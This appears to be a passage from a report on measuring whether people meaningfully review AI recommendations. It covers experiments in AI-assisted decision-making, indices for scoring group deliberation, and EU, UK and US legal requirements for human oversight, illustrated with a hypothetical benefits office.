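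A newer approach has the AI question the person's reasons. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 402 people online to put houses into one of three price bands. Everyone had to pick out the features of the house that supported their answer and say how confident they were. For one group, the system then looked for three kinds of flaw in the argument: a missing feature, an unreliable one, and a good case for a different answer. To find a missing feature, it calculated how much adding the feature would change its own confidence in the person's answer:

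change = P(answer | person's features + new feature) − P(answer | person's features)

Suppose the system's confidence that a house belongs in the top band is 60% based on the features the person chose, and 72% once kitchen quality is added. This 12-point change exceeds the researchers' four-point threshold, so the system brings up kitchen quality. It prompts the person to say how that feature would affect their own confidence, gives its own figure, and then shows evidence from past sales, without ever revealing which band it would choose.

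People whom the system questioned ended up with its wrong answers less often than people who got an ordinary recommendation and explanation (54% against 67%), but they also departed from its right answers more often (28% against 20%). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The questioned group rated the mental demand higher (3.9 out of 5, against 3.3).

The questioning probably reduced over-reliance beyond any effect of hiding the AI's answer. Among people who had first disagreed with the AI, those who were questioned switched to its hidden answer 24% of the time. The figure was 39% in another group, who also saw no recommendation but were shown evidence for and against each band, and 41% among people who saw the recommendation. In the questioned group, over-reliance fell significantly among people who knew something about property, were very familiar with AI or had a degree,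 but not among those with less knowledge or education.

Whether an office should question people this way depends on how often its AI is wrong. In the experiment, the AI was right about eight houses in ten. Per ten houses, people who were questioned adopted about 0.25 fewer wrong answers and rejected about 0.63 more right ones. At those rates, questioning is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does at least two and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the AI is right 90% of the time, as in the benefits office, accepting a wrong answer would have to do more than five times as much harm.

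## The quality of debate in groups that use AI

Suppose the benefits office sends requests for hardship payments to a panel of three, who read the file and the AI's recommendation before they meet. The entry in the minutes is usually "Panel agreed with the recommendation", so a reader can't tell whether the members argued for half an hour or not at all.

AI advice can weaken a discussion or improve it. If every member reads the recommendation beforehand, they may all arrive with the same view and find nothing to discuss. If the chair reads it out at the start, members with doubts may assume that the matter is settled. But the advice may include a fact or an argument that nobody on the panel had noticed. To find out which happened, the office needs to know what members thought and knew before the meeting, as well as what they said in it.

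### When each member knows something different

A panel has an advantage over a single officer mainly when its members know different things. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, which are decisions where the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option and members can find the best one only by pooling what each of them alone knows. Groups are bad at this. In Stasser and Titus's original 1985 experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were divided among members.

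Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether disagreement helps groups make better decisions. Groups of three students had to choose one of four pilots for an airline. Candidate C was the best, but most of his strengths were each known to only one member.

| | All the information | What each member saw |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate C | 7 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
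| Candidates A, B and D (each) | 4 strengths, 6 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 2 weaknesses |

The students studied their information and privately wrote down which candidate they preferred. The researchers then used these preferences to form groups, each of which had to reach a unanimous decision.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
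| They disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one preferred C | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when everybody was wrong, apparently because it made people talk more. Groups that disagreed mentioned 71% of the available information and talked for 26 minutes on average, while unanimous groups mentioned 54% and talked for 15 minutes. Members of one unanimous group compared preferences and stopped without exchanging any facts.

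*The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001) reported an earlier experiment that could not separate the effect of disagreement from the benefit of having a member who was right. Groups of three chose among three candidates, so whenever all the members preferred different candidates, one of them had to prefer the best. The pilot experiment solved that problem by including a fourth candidate. Still, its difference between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.044), and the researchers could not assign students to groups entirely at random. They also told the students that one candidate was clearly the best, which a real panel rarely knows.

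The pilot experiment involved no AI, but a panel whose members have all accepted the AI's recommendation before they meet closely resembles the 28 unanimous groups. The risk is greatest when the AI has only the information that every member has. For example, it may have the application form, while one member has visited the family's home and another has spoken to the landlord. But an AI that has read documents the members skipped can pool some of the information for them.

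The experiment suggests four measures for a panel:

| Measure | What the office counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion | Pairs of members who privately preferred different options before the meeting | A two-to-one split gives 2 of 3 pairs |
| Unshared facts mentioned | Relevant facts known to only one member that came up in the discussion | 7 of 12 |
| Options considered | Options that someone gave a reason for or against | 3 of 4 |
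| Changes of mind with reasons | Members whose private choice changed and who can name the fact or argument that changed it | 1 of 2 |

Before the meeting, each member can list the facts she considers important, and an analyst can compare the lists to find the unshared ones. The office should also note which facts the AI's summary left out. Klocke (2007) points out that a fact mentioned in the meeting can affect the decision only if the others notice and understand it. A private question afterwards, such as "What did you learn that you didn't know before?", would show whether they did.

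### Scoring what people say

Those measures count facts and opinions, but they don't assess how well members argue. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, created the Discourse Quality Index to do this. They based it on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of good debate, in which people justify their claims, respect one another, consider the common good and look for agreement. Coders score every speech that contains a demand (a proposal about what the group should or should not do) in seven categories.

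Suppose the AI recommends refusing a hardship payment because a family's income in March was above the limit. The chair opens with "We should refuse, because that's what the AI recommends." Amir disagrees: "We should pay. The AI is right about March, but that was overtime, and the father has since lost the job, so they're now under the limit. And if they're evicted, rehousing them will cost taxpayers more than this payment." Lena says, "Refuse. People in arrears always have a sad story." The chair proposes a compromise: "Amir has a point about the overtime. Let's pay one month's rent now, which stops the eviction, and decide the rest when we see the next payslip."

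| Category | Codes | Chair | Amir | Lena | Chair again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0 = disturbed by an interruption; 1 = normal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0 = no reason; 1 = a reason without a clear link to the demand; 2 = one complete justification; 3 = two or more | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Content of justification | 0 = a group's interests; 1 = neutral; 2a = the greatest good for the greatest number; 2b = helping the worst off | 1 | 0, 2a | 0 | 0 |
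| Respect for the groups affected | 0 = only negative remarks; 1 = implicit respect; 2 = explicit respect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Respect for others' demands | As above | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 = ignored; 1 = mentioned but belittled; 2 = mentioned neutrally; 3 = valued | – | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0 = holds a position; 1 = a compromise for some other agenda; 2 = a compromise on this one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

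The dashes mean that nobody had yet made a rival demand or a counterargument. Some codes are open to dispute. For example, another coder might count a family facing eviction among the worst off and add a 2b.

Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index on 56 speeches from a 1998 House of Commons debate on women's issues. Scores for justification, respect for groups and any appeal to the common good (counted as 0 or 1) tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers added them into a total from 0 to 6. The speeches averaged 4.0. The panel's four speeches would score 2, 5, 1 and 3, an average of 2.75. But scores for respect for others' demands tended to fall as the other scores rose in the few speeches where the researchers could compare them, so an office should check which scores rise together before adding them up. Bächtiger and Lindell note that research has not produced threshold values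 for high and low quality.

Two coders agreed on 91.5% of their judgements about the debate. They agreed on 73% of judgements about the level of justification, which is probably the most useful category for an office. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.62 for that category. Both coders had helped to design the index, so ordinary staff might agree less often.

The index is meant to suit any recorded debate, but it has several gaps when used in a workplace. Amir would score 3 for justification even if the father still had his job, because coders don't check facts. A member who read out the AI's reasons would score as well as one who had worked them out. Everyone gets full marks for participation even if a junior member is afraid to speak, because the index scores only speeches. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that other settings need a better measure of who gets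 to take part.

The index also rewards compromise. If the family is legally entitled to the full payment, paying one month's rent is a worse decision than the one Amir proposed. An office that uses the index for entitlement decisions should leave out the compromise category and add one that records whether each speaker cites evidence from the case or only the AI's recommendation.

### Whether preferences fit reasons

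People can debate politely and still choose an option that doesn't follow from what they believe. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, criticise the Discourse Quality Index for judging procedure without showing whether people weigh all the relevant considerations. Their Deliberative Reason Index compares what members think about an issue with what they want to do about it. The calculation works as follows:

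1. Before and after the discussion, each member privately sorts 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree", and ranks a small set of options.
2. For every pair of members, the analyst calculates how closely their views on the statements correlate (*r*ₛ) and how closely their rankings of the options correlate (*r*ₒ).
3. If two people agree about the options exactly as much as they agree about the statements, the pair is perfectly consistent. The pair's distance from that ideal is *d* = |*r*ₛ − *r*ₒ| ÷ √2.
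4. The analyst averages the distances for each member and converts them into a score in which smaller distances count as better. The members' scores together give the group's. Random answers score about 0, and most groups fall between 0 and 1.

Members can therefore disagree strongly and still score well, provided they disagree about the statements as much as about the options. When an Australian citizens' jury began discussing a road through the Daintree rainforest, its members largely agreed about the considerations but not about what to do, which Niemeyer and colleagues blame on misleading political claims from both sides. The group's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49 during the discussion.

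Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied. In a Swedish experiment, they rose in both groups that deliberated but not in a comparison group that only answered the survey. Scores rose most where members first spent time building the group, for instance by writing their own rules for discussion. Without this, expecting to influence policy directly may have made people reason worse about complex issues. This is a concern for workplace panels, because their decisions nearly always take effect.

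Suppose the hardship panel ranks five options, and the members' views on the statements stay the same throughout:

| Pair | Agreement on statements | Agreement on options before | Distance before | Agreement on options after | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair and Lena | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| Chair and Amir | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Lena and Amir | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.78 | 0.6 | 0.00 |
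| Average | | | 0.59 | | 0.05 |

The panel's score would rise sharply even though only Amir has changed his ranking. He may have been convinced by his colleagues' arguments or grown tired of opposing two people and an AI. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity should lower the score, because people would converge on an option without converging on the considerations. That is true only if members don't already agree more about the considerations than about the options. The members of this panel already did, so even if Amir only gave in, the higher score would suggest that the panel's reasoning had improved.

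An AI could also raise the score by giving everyone the same ready-made way of thinking about the case. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that adopting an expert's framework could have this effect. They consider it unlikely in their forums because members heard advocates from different sides, a protection that a panel with one AI lacks.

The index is also unsuitable for single yes-or-no claims. With only two options to rank, any two people either agree or disagree completely, so their correlation is always 1 or −1. The index works better for a policy question, such as which claims the office should exempt from AI recommendations. Free software, such as CRAN's *deliberr* (2025) package, can calculate the index. The package can also generate survey answers with a language model, but these would not show what the office's own staff think.

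### Groups that receive AI advice

In a 2023 experiment, Chiang and colleagues had individuals and groups of three use an AI to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The groups followed the AI more than the individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. In a 2024 experiment, Chiang and colleagues added a language model that played devil's advocate, arguing against either the AI's recommendation or the group's majority view. There was some evidence that the versions that challenged the recommendation helped groups rely on it more appropriately.

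In *Too Late to Prune*, a 2026 study described earlier, teams that had AI early in their search for ideas produced more creative work, which suggests that the timing of advice matters. A panel might therefore benefit from asking an AI for options early and for its recommendation later, though a result about creativity may not apply to benefit claims. The tie-breaker method of Berger and colleagues, also described earlier and from 2026, beat ordinary AI advice overall without any discussion, which suggests that a group may not need to talk at all.

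The office can test the effect of timing by showing members the recommendation before the meeting in a random half of cases. In the other half, members would see it only after they had recorded their own judgements and discussed the file. Suppose panels that see it early mention 45% of the unshared facts and agree with the AI in 95% of cases, while the others mention 60% and agree in 85%. Seeing the recommendation early would then have reduced the information members shared. The office would need to re-review cases to learn whether it also led to worse decisions, because that depends on who was right where the two kinds of panel would have differed.

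### Arguing with an AI

An officer who works alone can argue with the AI instead of a panel. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 153 people who predicted whether applicants would get into graduate school. One group worked alone. A second made a prediction and then saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. People in the third group estimated how much each part of the application, such as grades, helped or hurt the applicant's chances, compared their estimates with the AI's, and discussed the differences with it in a chat.

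In the chat version, the AI could change its figures too. Its new figure was a weighted average of its own and the person's:

new figure = [(1 − *U*) × AI's figure + *S* × person's figure] ÷ (1 − *U* + *S*)

*U* is how uncertain the AI was, and *S* is how strong the system rated the person's argument. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades lower her chances by 10 points, and the person thinks they raise them by 5. If *U* is 0.4 and *S* is 0.3, the AI's estimate moves from −10 to −5.

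| | Explanation only | Discussion with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong (over-reliance) | 65% | 47% |
| Wrong when the AI was right (under-reliance) | 29% | 32% |
| Typical time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

The difference in under-reliance could be due to chance. Fifteen of the 48 people who held discussions noticed that the AI was biased in favour of American applicants, but discussion did not make people significantly more accurate than those who worked alone. Compared with an explanation, discussion took about 45 extra minutes of work for each additional correct prediction.

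The researchers chose hard cases on which the AI was right only half the time. If the rates in the table held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would get about 67% of decisions right with either kind of help. Ma and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to more accurate AI. They tested each person on only four decisions, and none of the participants were real admissions officers.

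*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three roles for an AI. In the experiment, 140 people sorted 20 news stories into business, entertainment or politics, which they could do with about 80% accuracy unaided. The AI either recommended an answer, set out evidence for and against each category, or played devil's advocate by arguing against the person's first answer, even when it matched the AI's own.

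When the AI was 65% accurate, the devil's advocate led people to follow less bad advice than a plain recommendation did, but also to reject more good advice. People were most accurate when the AI only set out the evidence, though the difference was significant only in comparison with the devil's advocate. When the AI was 90% accurate, a plain recommendation produced the most correct answers, and the devil's advocate again led people to reject more good advice. Each condition had only a little over 20 people. Tian and colleagues found a similar trade-off when their system questioned people's reasoning.

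### Real and assigned dissent

A devil's advocate is assigned to disagree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which assigning one improved group decisions, but note that the benefit may have come from the structure such techniques give a meeting. In their own experiment, members who disagreed actually held different views.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that it matters whether dissent is sincere. In her account, a minority that sincerely disagrees makes other people consider all the options, including some that neither side has proposed. In 2001 she and her colleagues found that sincere dissent stimulated better thinking than several forms of devil's advocacy. People can more easily dismiss an objection if they know the person making it doesn't believe it.

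By this reasoning, an AI devil's advocate is a weak substitute for a colleague who doubts the decision. It objects to every decision, so members can learn to ignore it, much as doctors ignore frequent drug warnings. It may still help if it brings up evidence nobody had mentioned, and the office can check this by counting the new facts it contributes.

The office can also measure how much of its panels' disagreement is real by comparing members' arguments with their private votes from before the meeting. Suppose members objected to the AI's recommendation in 30 cases, but in 24 of them the objector had privately voted for it. Most of the objections then didn't reflect what the objector believed. Amir's objection would count as real. Managers who want more objections like his could put people with different knowledge on the same panel, or let some members study the case without seeing the AI's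 answer.

### When more debate makes things worse

Counting contributions to a debate can reward a panel for talking without thinking. A long discussion may also help the most senior person get their way. Suppose the chair of a three-person panel starts out alone in 20 cases, and the panel ends up agreeing with the chair in 17. When another member starts out alone, suppose the panel ends up agreeing with that member in only 4 of 40 cases. Reviewing the cases again would show whether the chair is simply right more often. If not, members are deferring to rank, and the chair should speak last.

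Discussion can also push people further in the direction they already lean, which psychologists call group polarisation. Three members might rate the case for refusal at 6, 7 and 7 out of 10 before a meeting, and at 8, 8 and 9 after it. If they only repeated points they all knew, they became more certain without learning anything. For this reason, Niemeyer and colleagues distrust changes of opinion as a measure of good deliberation. An office should count a change of mind as a sign of good debate only when the member can name a fact or argument that was new to her. An AI makes it harder to judge whether members learned from each other, because three members who have read the same AI summary may each present its points as independent support.

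In the pilot experiment, groups that disagreed talked for nearly 11 minutes longer than unanimous ones, or about 32 minutes of combined time for three people. When nobody started with the right answer, disagreement raised the success rate by 19 percentage points, so each additional correct choice took nearly three hours of staff time. When someone in the group already preferred the right candidate, each additional correct choice took about one hour. That time is justified if a wrong decision would make a family homeless, but it is too much for a small claim that the office could easily correct later.

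### Coding transcripts with language models

Coding a meeting by hand takes longer than holding it, so a language model that could do the coding would let an office score every panel. Checking a transcript against a list of 12 unshared facts suits a model better than the rest of the work, because it mostly requires recognising paraphrases. In the pilot experiment, two trained people who did this check agreed on 87% of coded statements, which gives the office a standard to compare a model with.

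Judging the quality of an argument is harder. The Discourse Quality Index lets a speaker leave a step unstated if everyone would clearly understand it. A model that hasn't been given the office's rules could miss such a step, or add one the speaker didn't intend. Sarcasm may depend on tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out. A model that scores AI-written text more highly may also give higher scores to members who recite the AI's explanation.

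The office can check a model against two human coders, as it would for written reasons, but it should measure agreement separately for each category, because overall agreement can hide a complete failure on rare events. If ten of 200 speeches propose a compromise, a model that never identifies one still agrees with the human coder 95% of the time, but its kappa is zero. Human coders have the same problem to a lesser degree. In the House of Commons debate, the coders agreed on 89% of their judgements about respect for counterarguments, but their kappa was only 0.56 because counterarguments were rare.

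The office can also test for bias by changing who is credited with an argument. It could take 50 speeches that cite the AI, replace "the AI says" with "a colleague says", and have the model score both versions. If the scores change, the source is affecting the model's scores. A similar test would swap the names of the chair and a junior member.

Until a model passes these checks, the office could use it to list the facts, options and proposals in a transcript, each with the passage where it appears, and leave people to judge the arguments. Someone should read a few whole transcripts to find what the model missed, because checking only the passages it listed would not reveal omissions. Members should know who will see the recording, since a junior officer who expects her manager to see it may not voice her doubts about the AI.

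## What the law asks organisations to show

Several laws treat a decision differently when no person really took part in it, so officers who approve claims without examining them can change which law applies to the benefits office's decisions. A family that challenges a refusal may argue that the AI made it, and the office then needs evidence that a person did. The laws use words such as "meaningful" and "effectively" to describe the required review, but mostly leave organisations to work out how to prove that a review met that standard.

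### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The provider, usually the company that makes the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what an overseer must be able to do but includes no way to prove that they can.

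| The overseer must be able to | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Officers can say which claims the AI tends to get wrong |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Catch rates for planted errors, and how often officers give up a right first judgement |
| Interpret the output correctly | Officers can explain what a sample recommendation means and what it leaves out |
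| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Overrides that took effect, and the extra work each one required |
| Stop the system | The record of a drill or a real stoppage |

Article 14 requires the system to enable people to do these things, so a system may comply even if an officer who could have overridden its recommendation never opened the file. Awareness of automation bias is especially easy to show on paper, since an officer can finish a training course on it and still approve claims without reading them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

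The article also does not specify how effective oversight must be. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effectiveness: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and making better decisions with the AI than either the person or the AI would make alone. The benefits office can show that its officers detect some errors, but not that they decide better with the AI, since officers and AI together did slightly worse than the AI alone.

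The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The benefits office would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

Six months is a short time for measuring reviewers. If an office handles 1,000 judge-first claims a year and deletes each record after six months, it will hold about 500 at any time. At the rates in the example, the officer would be right and the AI wrong in only about 40 of those.

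The logs need not include much about the reviewer either. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires them to record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. They must record who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. There, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

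Organisations do not have to comply with these high-risk duties yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

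Bauer reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer who has no real power to overturn its output. The draft was open for consultation until June 2026.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented.

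Under the European guidelines, a person's signature alone does not take a decision outside Article 22, because an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer should consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The organisation should also record in its data protection impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage.

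A decision can count as automated before it reaches the person who signs it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used to assess loan applications. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

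The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly". Suppose the benefits office buys its recommendations from a contractor, and a claimant's lawyer points out that 898 of 1,000 decisions match them. The office could reply that officers had reached the same answer on their own in 740 of those 898 cases. The lawyer would have a stronger case by pointing out that officers gave way in 158 of the 260 cases where they first disagreed with the recommendation. It is uncertain whether a court would find either figure persuasive, but an office that never recorded officers' first judgements could calculate only the overall match rate of 89.8%.

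### The Dutch tax authority and the regulator's guidance

The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, had trouble doing so. *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) is advice from the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, on software that selects tax returns and benefit applications. The regulator later raised three concerns about the Belastingdienst. According to the Belastingdienst's summary, one was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to show that it did. Without records, an outsider can't tell these two failures apart. A letter from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) lists the requirement that significant consequences follow a risk selection only after meaningful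 human intervention.

The regulator published general guidance in July 2025. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that human intervention should serve a practical purpose and not be merely symbolic. The consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), says that reviewers need room to consider facts the algorithm ignores. For example, an algorithm may treat an exceptionally high amount as a sign of fraud when a person would see a misplaced comma. Without that room, the decision may still count as solely automated.

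The draft also says reviewers should understand roughly how the algorithm reaches its results, and raises the question of whether they could make the decision without it. It sets no ideal review time because the time needed depends on the decision. To illustrate authority, it describes a manager who is alerted that an employee is underperforming. He sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has told him how to correct the system.

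Two of the draft's suggestions would produce measurable evidence. An organisation can use a judge-first procedure, asking reviewers to decide several cases before the algorithm gives its output and then comparing the answers. It can also mix randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm has flagged, so that reviewers can't assume every case is suspicious.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist

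The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, has gone further in naming measures. Its 2025 paper on human oversight challenged the assumption that people who are allowed to override a system are able to do so. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes how Polish job centres used an algorithm to classify job seekers between 2014 and 2019. Advisers were formally allowed to change the classification, but heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines often prevented them from doing so effectively.

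EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns the paper's analysis into questions an institution can ask itself. It gives error detection rate and override frequency as examples of performance indicators. It also suggests:

- recording and analysing every override
- planting anomalies where this is safe, and documenting how accurately and quickly staff respond
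- testing staff periodically without the system
- recording how often reviewers disagree with one another
- auditing a sample of decision logs, for example 10%, that includes both positive and negative outcomes.

The EDPS describes the checklist as a self-assessment, not a formal test of compliance, and sets no target for any of the rates. An institution could satisfy most of the checklist and still know little about how well its reviewers perform. For example, a 10% sample of the benefits office's 1,000 claims would contain only about five of the 52 AI errors that officers accepted.

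A low or high override rate can also count against an organisation. A very low rate may suggest that officers approve everything, while under the checklist, frequent intervention is a sign that the system is deficient and should not be in use.

### The United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can further define meaningful involvement by regulation.

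An empty review has different consequences in the UK than in the EU. UK organisations may now automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. But they have to tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention. An office that wrongly treats its officers' clicks as meaningful involvement may therefore fail to offer families these safeguards.

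In its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act, the ICO expects reviewers to weigh up and interpret the AI's recommendation, take account of other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. It also tells organisations to analyse how often and why reviewers accept or reject the AI's output. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed it, their decisions may count as solely automated. Under the guidance, a high agreement rate is therefore a reason to ask for better evidence, but is not proof by itself.

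### The United States

Human-review duties in the United States come largely from the states. Spatola cites Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as states building stronger frameworks for AI in government, through measures such as inventories, impact assessments and human review.

California's privacy regulator has written one of the most specific definitions of human involvement. Its rules cover businesses that use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If nobody meets these conditions, the business must give people notice, access to information about the decision and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out. Businesses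 that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

These requirements nearly match the definition of a deliberative decision, except that California does not require the person to explain the reasons for her decision. The rules apply to businesses, so they would not cover a public benefits office but could cover a company that screens tenants.

Some health insurance laws specify who must make decisions about medical necessity. Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since 1 July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review denials based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from another source. California's SB 1120 reserves decisions about medical necessity for a licensed physician or another qualified health professional.

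Neither law sets a minimum review time. ProPublica reported that Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds reviewing each claim, a figure Cigna disputes. An average that short would be hard to reconcile with independent judgement. It would be less clear whether an average of thirty seconds was too short.

### Duties without numbers

| Law | What the reviewer must know | What power she must have | What the organisation must record | Figure required |
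|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The system's limits, how to read its output, and the risk of over-reliance | To disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system | System logs for at least six months | None |
| GDPR, Article 22, with the European guidelines | Enough to assess all the relevant data | To change the decision | The degree and stage of human involvement | None |
| UK Act, with ICO guidance | How to weigh up and interpret the output | To go against the recommendation | How often and why reviewers accept or reject it | Counts, but no threshold |
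| California's rules | How to interpret and use the output | To make or change the decision | No record of each review specified | None |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | Medicine, as the insurer's medical director | To reach an independent judgement | Not specified | None |

A good reason not to require a minimum override rate is that officers could meet it while making less accurate decisions. Suppose a law required officers to override at least 5% of recommendations. Officers who had no objections could comply by overriding the recommendations on 50 of the 1,000 claims, chosen at random. If the AI is right 90% of the time, about 45 of those overrides would replace a right answer with a wrong one and five would correct an error. Accuracy would fall from 90% to 86%.

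When the law specifies no measure, an organisation can choose the evidence that makes it look good. Bauer argues that outsiders can see whether somebody was assigned and trained, but not whether that person could catch a failure. Bauer proposes instead that the provider of human back-up promise compensation if the back-up fails, since an incompetent provider could not afford to make that promise. The argument comes from a mathematical model, and Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has yet recognised the interest such a promise would protect.

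### Who takes the blame

Some critics object to any reliance on human review as a legal safeguard. Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, so the policies give false assurance and make flawed systems look legitimate. Spatola calls this "procedural theater". Experiments on automation bias support Green's claim about people's abilities, but performance varies too much between settings to show that oversight always fails.

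Formal review can also shift blame onto the reviewer. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but Elish's "moral crumple zone" protects the system at the expense of the person nearest to it. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*, several organisations and experts raised a similar objection when the regulator consulted on its guidance, warning against making individual reviewers accountable for errors caused by broader organisational choices.

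Better records could make it easier to blame one officer for an organisation's failure. If a family loses its home after being wrongly refused benefits, the benefits office's log will name the officer and show that she spent 20 seconds on the file. It won't show that her manager expected 100 decisions that day, or that supervisors queried every override of the AI, unless the office records those facts too. The EDPS checklist for institutions includes setting a maximum workload and looking for the root causes of a failure instead of a scapegoat.

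Green would require evidence earlier. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes his proposal for institutional oversight, under which an agency must justify and evaluate its use of an algorithm and submit it to democratic review. An agency that planned to rely on human reviewers would first need evidence that they could do the job. The benefits office would have to test its officers with realistic errors before they handled a real claim. If they missed half of the serious errors, the office could not present their review as an adequate safeguard against those errors, however well it had trained them.

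## Running the measures and acting on them

Officers who pass a test before the AI goes live may still review badly a year later, so the benefits office has to keep measuring. It doesn't have the resources to use every measure for every kind of work. It should choose a few, based mainly on how many similar decisions it makes and whether anyone later learns the right answers.

### Choosing measures for three kinds of work

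| | Many similar decisions with known outcomes | Few weighty decisions without known outcomes | Open-ended work with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Housing claims | Hardship panel | Letters, policy papers, spreadsheets |
| Measures | RAIR and RSR, catch rate with false alarms, accuracy compared with the AI alone | Private votes before the meeting, unshared facts mentioned, rubric scores | Errors left in the finished work, key facts checked at the source, unaided test |
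| Sample | One claim in ten judge-first, plus 40 planted errors a month | Every decision | 50 finished pieces a quarter, with their chats |
| Frequency | Catch rate monthly, the rest quarterly | After each decision, pooled once a year | Quarterly, with the unaided test twice a year |
| Owner | A quality team outside the officers' line of management | Someone who does not sit on the panel | A senior colleague who did not work on the pieces |

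The main risk in sampling housing claims is missing an error that affects only one type of claim. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (2026) makes a similar point about spreadsheets, arguing that AI may reduce small slips such as mistyped syntax but can also create errors that repeat wherever someone reuses a formula. If the AI misapplies a rule that affects 1% of claims, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of those claims. The office should therefore include a few claims of every type in its sample and weight the results by how common each type is.

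The hardship panel makes too few decisions for percentages to be precise. If its members raise the important unshared facts in 15 of 30 cases, the 95% interval runs from 33% to 67%. The owner should read every record and look for recurring faults, such as a chair who always speaks first. Once a year, a second panel could also decide five closed cases without seeing the AI's recommendation. Where the panels differ, comparing their reasons would be more useful than counting the disagreements.

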